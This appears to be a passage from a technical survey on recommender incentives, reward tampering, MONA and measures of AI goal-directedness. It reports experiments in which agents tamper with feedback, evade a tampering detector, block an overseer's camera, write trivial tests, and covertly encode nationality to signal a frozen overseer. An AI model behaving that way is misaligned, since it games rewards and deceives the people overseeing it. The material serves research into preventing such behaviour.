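Over several steps, experiments alone are generally not enough. Suppose a post also affects whether users come back. Users who return more often click more, and the objective should count this effect. They also see more posts, which change their opinions, and the objective should ignore that effect. To separate the two effects, the designers would need to know how a user would behave if they returned as often as they would after the polarising post, but their opinions developed as if they had returned only as often as after the balanced post. An experiment can't show this because the same user can't have both histories.

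Farquhar and colleagues rely here on a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), which states when experiments can identify a path-specific effect. The effect is not identifiable if the action influences a variable that affects the outcome through both a path the objective counts and a path it leaves out. In a simulation, designers can make the extra independence assumptions that solve the problem. With real users, they may at best be able to bound the effect.

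A bad estimate doesn't bring the incentive back, because the training diagram still has no path from the action to the delicate state. But a bad estimate can still change what the system does. If the true baseline share of extreme users is 10% and the platform estimates 20%, the system will show the polarising post.

### Barging past a person

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can barge them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state. The training reward has no penalty for barging, but the corrected score subtracts 11 for it.

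| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent holds the person's position fixed when it scores its actions, so barging never appears to open the short way. In the last row, the agent sometimes barges by accident and then takes the short way, since the person is already in the river. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the agent adapts to changes in the delicate state without trying to cause them. However, the agent also continues toward its ice cream while the person is in the water, because neither its reward nor its objective gives it a reason to help.

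A designer could have fixed this task by subtracting the penalty for barging from the reward. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

### Drift without an incentive

The second test used the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. Population-based training uses a score to decide which recommenders to copy. They changed this score to measure how well each recommender would have done if preferences had followed a baseline. They tried all three kinds of baseline, with random recommendations as the policy baseline.

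Over 100 runs, each version reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary population-based training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training time increased by less than 15%. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, ended with more drift.

But preferences still drifted under every version, and even when the site recommended articles at random. Simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so an accurate recommender, which shows each user the same topic repeatedly, speeds up the drift even when it has no incentive to do so. Preferences here are unstable, so removing the incentive to change them does not stop them from changing.

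The same is true of the earlier variant of the running example in which opinions do not affect clicks. In that variant, every user clicks on the polarising post with probability 0.6 and on the balanced one with probability 0.5. A path-specific objective does not change either score, so the system still polarises its users.

### Penalising the change itself

If side effects matter, designers can penalise the change directly. In that variant, a penalty of more than 0.2 clicks for each user who turns extreme would make the balanced post the better choice. In the original example, the penalty would have to exceed 0.44.

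Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, develop a more general version that does not require anyone to say which preferences are bad. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. The recommender's objective then gives equal weight to the value of users' choices according to their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

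They tested this on simulated users, with recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement. When the recommender trained directly on these users, the penalty lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 but raised the value of users' choices, judged by their initial preferences, from −0.08 to 6.21. The results were similar when it trained only on the learned model of the users. The researchers built the simulation so that a long-term recommender would manipulate its users, which means we can't infer from it how often real recommenders do.

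A penalty, unlike a path-specific objective, can give the system an incentive to keep users as they are, which Krueger and colleagues wanted to avoid. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody should want a system that tries to keep preferences static, and that their method will also penalise some harmless changes.

### Frozen user models and decoupled approval

Farquhar and colleagues show that several older proposals are versions of their scheme. Rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted by a frozen user model amounts to holding preferences fixed, provided the model predicts what unaffected users would do. Decoupled approval protects the delicate state, which here is the process that produces the reward. Its policy baseline is the agent's own current policy, but with a separately drawn action.

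Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced this last method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A supervisor scores actions by how good they are, including their later consequences, so the agent only has to maximise its immediate score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

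For example, suppose the supervisor gives useful work a score of 1 and gives −1 for pressing a button that adds 10 to the score the agent receives. An agent scored on the action it carries out gets 9 for pressing the button and 1 for working, so it learns to press. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 arrives equally often whether the agent asks for feedback on working or on pressing, so working still scores 2 points more on average.

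The researchers tested this in a 3D environment where agents collect apples and can corrupt their feedback by moving the blocks that record it. Some agents used policy gradients, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
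| Approval of the action carried out, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Trained on rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and maximising only the immediate score. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The agent with a tampering detector learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time.

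The theoretical guarantee holds only if tampering changes the score by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. An action that makes people approve of that same action would violate it, as when an assistant's flattery persuades a user that flattery is helpful. The approval in the experiment also came from a network trained on the true rewards. Human supervisors would cost more, and they would have to judge actions whose results they never see.

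### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) applies half of this approach to language models, leaving out the second action. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists it among the methods for preventing deception that takes several steps. The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful an action will be later, and training ignores the rewards of later actions, so the system can learn to plan ahead only in ways whose usefulness the overseer can see.

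In the running example, when opinions change between visits, a system trained this way starts with the balanced post, which gets 0.48 immediate clicks against 0.45 for the alternative, unless the overseer approves of polarising users. The method doesn't help when the post changes opinions before the click, because the system then gets the whole gain from changing them in a single step. The system also still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action.

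The researchers compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both the same rewards at each step:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.
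- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. With MONA, it pushed in a single box as intended.

Whether this method removes the incentive depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers also replaced the overseer's judgement with the results of letting a frozen copy of the model finish each case. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. At the extreme, an overseer who waited for the final reward and based approval on it would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. In the recommender with repeat visits, an overseer who approved posts according to users' later clicks would bring back the incentive to polarise those users.

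MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand along with the bad ones. The MONA paper's example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. Top players at first thought it was a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game. A short horizon can also hide the harm done by influencing users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of clickbait, which gets clicks now but erodes users' trust, and notes that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. Under MONA, the overseer has to foresee such harm. The MONA researchers thought the method was unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

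Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied the box-pushing task with approval from a trained model instead of a perfect overseer. In the original project's released data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. With the best of these trained models as overseer, the agent didn't cheat either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

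The agent rarely completed the task, so it had little opportunity to cheat, and the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setup once. Longer training might make the agent more useful or teach it to block the camera.

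## What the results say about where a goal is located

An incentive analysis shows which behaviour would score well, but not what has the goal of scoring well. "This recommender has an incentive to control its users" could be a claim about the training process, the policy it produces, or the two together. Researchers have proposed several tests for attributing a goal, which can give different results for the same system. Some researchers doubt that goals have an objective location.

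### The process that adapts

Kenton and colleagues' definition places the recommender's goal in its training process, because training would have produced a different policy if posts had affected clicks differently. They take the idea from Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons. The main argument for locating the goal in training is that only training explains why the frozen recommender shows polarising posts.

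A frozen policy can still pursue an outcome competently, which may not be the one that training rewarded. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and continued to the end of the level as skilfully as before. The training process had adapted to rewards for coins, but to predict what the deployed agent will do, we need to know that it heads for the end of the level.

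In the forum discussion of Kenton and colleagues' method, Everitt suggested a possibly useful distinction between systems that inherit their agency from the evolution, design or training that made them and "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. He thought an ant probably would not be a proper agent but a human would, because humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described his thoughts on this as half-developed. By this standard, a language model that adapts during a conversation would have some agency of its own, while the frozen recommender would have none.

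### The policy whose behaviour a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a test that we can apply to a frozen policy. A policy is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it optimises that function. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the policy with hypothetical agents that pursue the goal with different levels of skill. For each level of expected utility, the hypothetical agent is the most random policy that reaches it, so we assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its skill. For a single decision, the score is

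$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}^D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\right],$$

where π is the real policy, π′ ranges over the hypothetical agents, and |D| is the number of available actions. In words, the score is how much better the best-fitting hypothetical agent predicts the real choices than a uniform guess does.

For example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent also does so 80% of the time, and the average log-probability it gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50. A coin flip gets −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the most possible with two actions. A policy that cannot affect its utility always scores 0.

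The test doesn't require labeling variables as mechanisms. According to the paper, this mouse is much like Kenton and colleagues' mouse on the ice, except that the location of the cheese is an ordinary variable. The discovery algorithm finds an agent only if the analyst labels the location as a mechanism, while MEG gives the same score either way.

However, the score depends on the environment as well as the policy. Our recommender always shows the polarising post, which gets the most clicks, so it scores 0.69 for clicks. If polarising posts stop changing opinions, the same policy always picks the post with fewer clicks. It still scores 0.69, because MEG scores a policy that reliably minimises a utility as highly as one that maximises it. The paper suggests giving such policies a negative score instead. The recommender's score would then go from 0.69 to −0.69 with no change to its policy.

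The score also depends on which outcomes the analyst considers. The recommender scores 0.69 for extreme opinions too, since the polarising post produces more of them. This doesn't show that extreme opinions are its final goal. The paper proves that if a set of variables blocks every path between the decision and its target, the policy must be at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. It calls these variables pseudo-terminal goals because they look like final goals from behaviour alone, though they may only be a means to the target.

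Conversely, a system can score 0 on a variable that it systematically influences. Suppose that half of users click only when their opinions are extreme and the other half only when their opinions are moderate. Suppose also that the recommender can tell the two groups apart, and that each post reliably produces one kind of opinion. The recommender would show polarising posts to the first group and balanced posts to the second, and would score 0.69 for clicks. But assuming that it prefers extreme or moderate opinions would not help us predict which post a user sees, so it would score 0 for opinions, even though it chooses every post for its effect on the user's opinions.

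### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with what it could achieve if it fully used its own capabilities. Their measure is

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of capabilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

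Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. The researchers estimate the 17 cm figure by testing each skill separately and simulating an agent that uses all of them.

The experiments tested eight models in March and April 2025, on tasks with three to five blocks. In some tasks, the models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement was noisy. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and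 Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about each model. These models are now far behind the best ones, so we can infer little about current systems from their scores. A more important limitation for locating a goal is that the measure covers only goals stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be putting less than full effort into its prompted goal or trading that goal off against another, and its score would be the same in either case.

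In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked for evidence inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square on a grid. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal.

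The model was less reliable when the grid contained a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The model might have valued the key for its own sake, or might have wrongly expected to need it later. These explanations imply different goals but predict much the same moves.

The researchers then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Such evidence can help distinguish a mistaken belief from an unexpected goal. But a model can represent where the goal square is without valuing reaching it, just as it can represent a user's opinion without having any use for it.

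### The outcomes a system intends

Ward and colleagues ask why an agent chose one action over another. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had it also been certain to produce that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

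Formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative and Y a set of variables. The main condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi}}],$$

where $Y_\pi$ means that Y takes the values it would have had under π. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set satisfies the condition. This allows for an agent with several reasons, such as someone who gives to charity both to help people and to get a tax deduction, while leaving out side effects such as the charity's newsletter.

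Ward and colleagues also let intentions vary with circumstances. In their example, a recommender shows addictive videos to keep people watching. If a user falls asleep with the app running, a video would have kept playing whichever one the system had chosen, so the system did not intend that viewing time. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's older definition of intending a particular outcome, the system can count as intending it if sleeping users are the best result for the system.

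The graphical condition for intention is the same as the path test for an instrumental control incentive, but an incentive can exist without an intention. In the original running example, the recommender intends to get clicks but does not intend to change opinions, because the polarising post would still be the better choice if users were going to become extreme anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to influence a variable gives the same result for the same reason. Testing opinions and clicks together as a set does not make the change in opinions intended, because clicks satisfy the condition by themselves, so the larger set is not minimal.

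The recommender gets many of its clicks by changing opinions, but the test does not detect the change because extreme opinions are useful to the recommender only in combination with the polarising post.

When opinions change between visits, however, a far-sighted recommender that shows polarising posts both times does intend to change them. Over two visits, it gets 0.45 + 0.70 = 1.15 clicks per user. If users were going to become extreme anyway, it could show the balanced post first and get 0.48 + 0.70 = 1.18. Its only reason to show the polarising post on the first visit is therefore to change opinions.

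Applying the formal definition directly requires knowing the agent's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version, in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes its policy. The two versions agree if the system responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when the change is a strict improvement. A frozen recommender that observes nothing cannot change its policy, so we would have to retrain it to run this test. Any intention we found would then belong to the training process.

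Systems that observe their surroundings can respond to changes in them without retraining. The CoinRun agent that heads for the end of the level keeps doing so when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stops heading for the end once it can get the coin nearby, which suggests that it did intend to get the coin.

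Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get the user to seek help.

Another case shows how easily the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make C-4. But the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or the mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In a conversation, telling a model that an outcome is already certain can also change what it believes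 or which of its goals takes priority.

### Whether a goal has an objective location

Kenton and colleagues concede that the labels "decision" and "utility" make sense only relative to the chosen variables. The labels still aren't arbitrary, because once the analyst has chosen the variables and how to change each one, experiments determine whether the policy responds to those changes. Two analysts who choose different variables can reach different labels even if they agree on the result of every experiment.

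Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first remove the cheese from the mouse example. Every route is then equally good at getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as an optimal search. They argue that a behavioural definition would therefore count any agent as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

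MEG avoids this result by giving a score of 0 to every policy that cannot affect its utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that maze, so the score does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but MEG measures evidence, and an empty maze provides none. The mouse might still run towards cheese if there were any, and we can find out by putting some in the maze. Everitt and colleagues' measure for language models is undefined in the empty maze, because the actual, random and best results are all equal, which makes the formula 0/0.

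They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the answer in this case depends on what we mean by affecting the utility. But if every move leads to the same expected utility, the only hypothetical agent is the one that moves at random, and MEG is 0 however we draw the arrows. The analyst still has to decide whether the moves differ in utility, for example because falling in later is better than falling in sooner.

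The argument about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to a goal, and it's unclear how to tell the more specific goal from the less specific one.

Experiments can separate some of these goals. We can swap the cheese for another kind or feed the mouse first. For the recommender, we could test whether its goal is only clicks or also gives some value to extreme opinions. Both goals favour the polarising post in the original example. If extreme users clicked as moderate users do, the balanced post would get 0.50 clicks and the polarising one 0.40. After retraining, a system whose goal was only clicks would switch to the balanced post, while one whose goal also counted each extreme user as worth more than 0.2 clicks would keep the polarising one.

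This experiment would not detect a smaller value, so we would need another in which the two posts' click counts were closer. However many experiments we run, some goals will fit all the results and differ only in situations we haven't tried. This limits how precisely we can describe a goal, but it doesn't make every description equally good. A safety analyst usually needs to rule out particular goals, and can design experiments to do that.

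MEG can sometimes pick out a narrower goal than the one in the reward. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, researchers computed optimal policies for a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence of a goal. But when they searched over possible utility functions, the best score they found stayed between about 32 and 35. The policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true reward did.

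Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. Different internal workings can produce the same goal, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent, as when a mouse searching for cheese knows only that it is looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, though Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers themselves may have been to blame. Arghal and colleagues' probes read the activations of a single model, which is an easier task, so their success doesn't contradict this result. It does show that some information about a goal can be recovered from inside a system.

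Rajcic and Søgaard also object that when several agents choose at the same time, such as two mice that each take account of the other, the number of strategies to consider grows exponentially. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity that is hard to compute may still have a definite value. They accept that the existing measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers make their modelling assumptions clear, and they recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

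### A short-sighted learner inside a selection loop

The tests give the most clearly different results for the earlier example of a platform that tries out several myopic recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks in the final week. The winner happened to show polarising posts from the start. Suppose the platform then freezes and deploys that recommender.

| Approach | What has the goal | Why |
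|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The selection loop | It would keep a different recommender if posts did not change opinions |
| Prediction | The winning policy | Later clicks explain its first post, which immediate clicks do not |
| Intention, judged by behaviour | The selection loop | An early polariser would have no advantage if users became extreme anyway |
| Intention, judged by beliefs | Perhaps nothing | The staff may never have considered opinions |
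| Relative to the diagram | Depends on the variables | The monthly trial may or may not be in the diagram |

The adaptation test depends on what would happen if polarising posts had no effect on opinions. A recommender that showed balanced posts would then win, with 0.48 clicks against 0.45. Each learner's own training would still respond only to immediate clicks, and the frozen winner would not respond at all.

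The first visit is crucial for the prediction test because a policy aimed at immediate clicks would start with the balanced post, while one aimed at later clicks would start with the polarising post. Both would show polarising posts by the final week, so an analyst who studied only that week could not tell them apart. The test also does not depend on how the policy arose, so the winner's score would be the same if the platform had picked it at random.

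The intention test gives two answers because the selection loop includes people. If users were going to become extreme anyway, the other myopic recommenders would also switch to polarising posts and reach 0.70 clicks by the final week. The loop therefore behaves as though it intends to change opinions. But under the version of the test based on beliefs, staff who look at nothing but a table of click rates intend only to get clicks.

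For most practical purposes, we don't have to choose a single answer. We should study the selection loop to predict what the platform will deploy next year, and the current recommender's policy to predict what that recommender will do tomorrow. The staff's intentions don't affect the users' opinions, though they may matter for deciding who is to blame.

### Changing, steering and valuing

Much of the confusion about where a goal is located comes from treating three claims as one:

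- The system's outputs change its later inputs, such as the opinions of the users it will see next.
- Something adapts its behaviour so as to bring about that change.
- Something values the changed world for its own sake.

The first claim can be true of a system with no goal at all, since even random recommendations made users' preferences drift in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. We can test the second claim by changing how posts affect opinions, letting the system retrain, and seeing whether its policy changes. For the third claim, we can use the test for terminal edges, in which we cut opinions off from their effects and see whether the policy still responds.

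A variant of the original recommender receives an extra 0.1 in reward for each extreme user. Both systems show the polarising post and have an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The change in opinions accounts for 0.25 of the original's reward of 0.70, and 0.30 of the variant's 0.76. If polarising posts stopped changing opinions, both systems would switch to the balanced post after retraining.

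The two recommenders differ only when opinions no longer affect clicks, as in the earlier case where half of all users click regardless. The original recommender then scores the same with either post. The other scores 0.56 with the polarising post and 0.51 with the balanced one, so it chooses the polarising post. It would switch if the balanced post made users extreme instead.

| Claim | Rewarded for clicks | Rewarded for clicks and extreme opinions |
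|---|---|---|
| Users' opinions change | Yes | Yes |
| Training adapts so as to change them | Yes | Yes |
| Training values extreme opinions for their own sake | No | Yes |

The response that remains in the second system is a terminal edge. Both systems have the instrumental control incentive and a high MEG score for opinions, so neither property can distinguish them. A terminal edge is better evidence, although it can also appear when the diagram omits an effect of opinions.

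If we already know the reward, *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* can help us decide where to draw utility nodes. It defines the value of x given y as

$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y),$$

which is what x adds once y is already the case. For the original recommender, an extreme opinion adds nothing once we know whether the user clicked. For the other, it adds 0.1, so the diagram needs a second utility node with an arrow from opinion. That node then has the terminal edge, and opinion becomes a chance node that affects both utilities.

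Under the condition, once we know a variable's direct effects, only its causes may further affect its value. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor considers giving an antibiotic to a patient with a risk factor for an adverse reaction. Once we know whether the drug relieved the symptoms and whether the patient had a reaction, the risk factor no longer affects the value of giving the drug. The condition assumes that the diagram includes every effect that two of its variables share. It is a standard for constructing utility functions, so it cannot show what a trained system values.

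The first two claims are true of the selection loop. The winning recommender changes its users' opinions, and the loop adapts to that effect even though the individual learners do not. The third claim is false, because the loop would no longer favour recommenders for making users extreme if opinions stopped affecting clicks.
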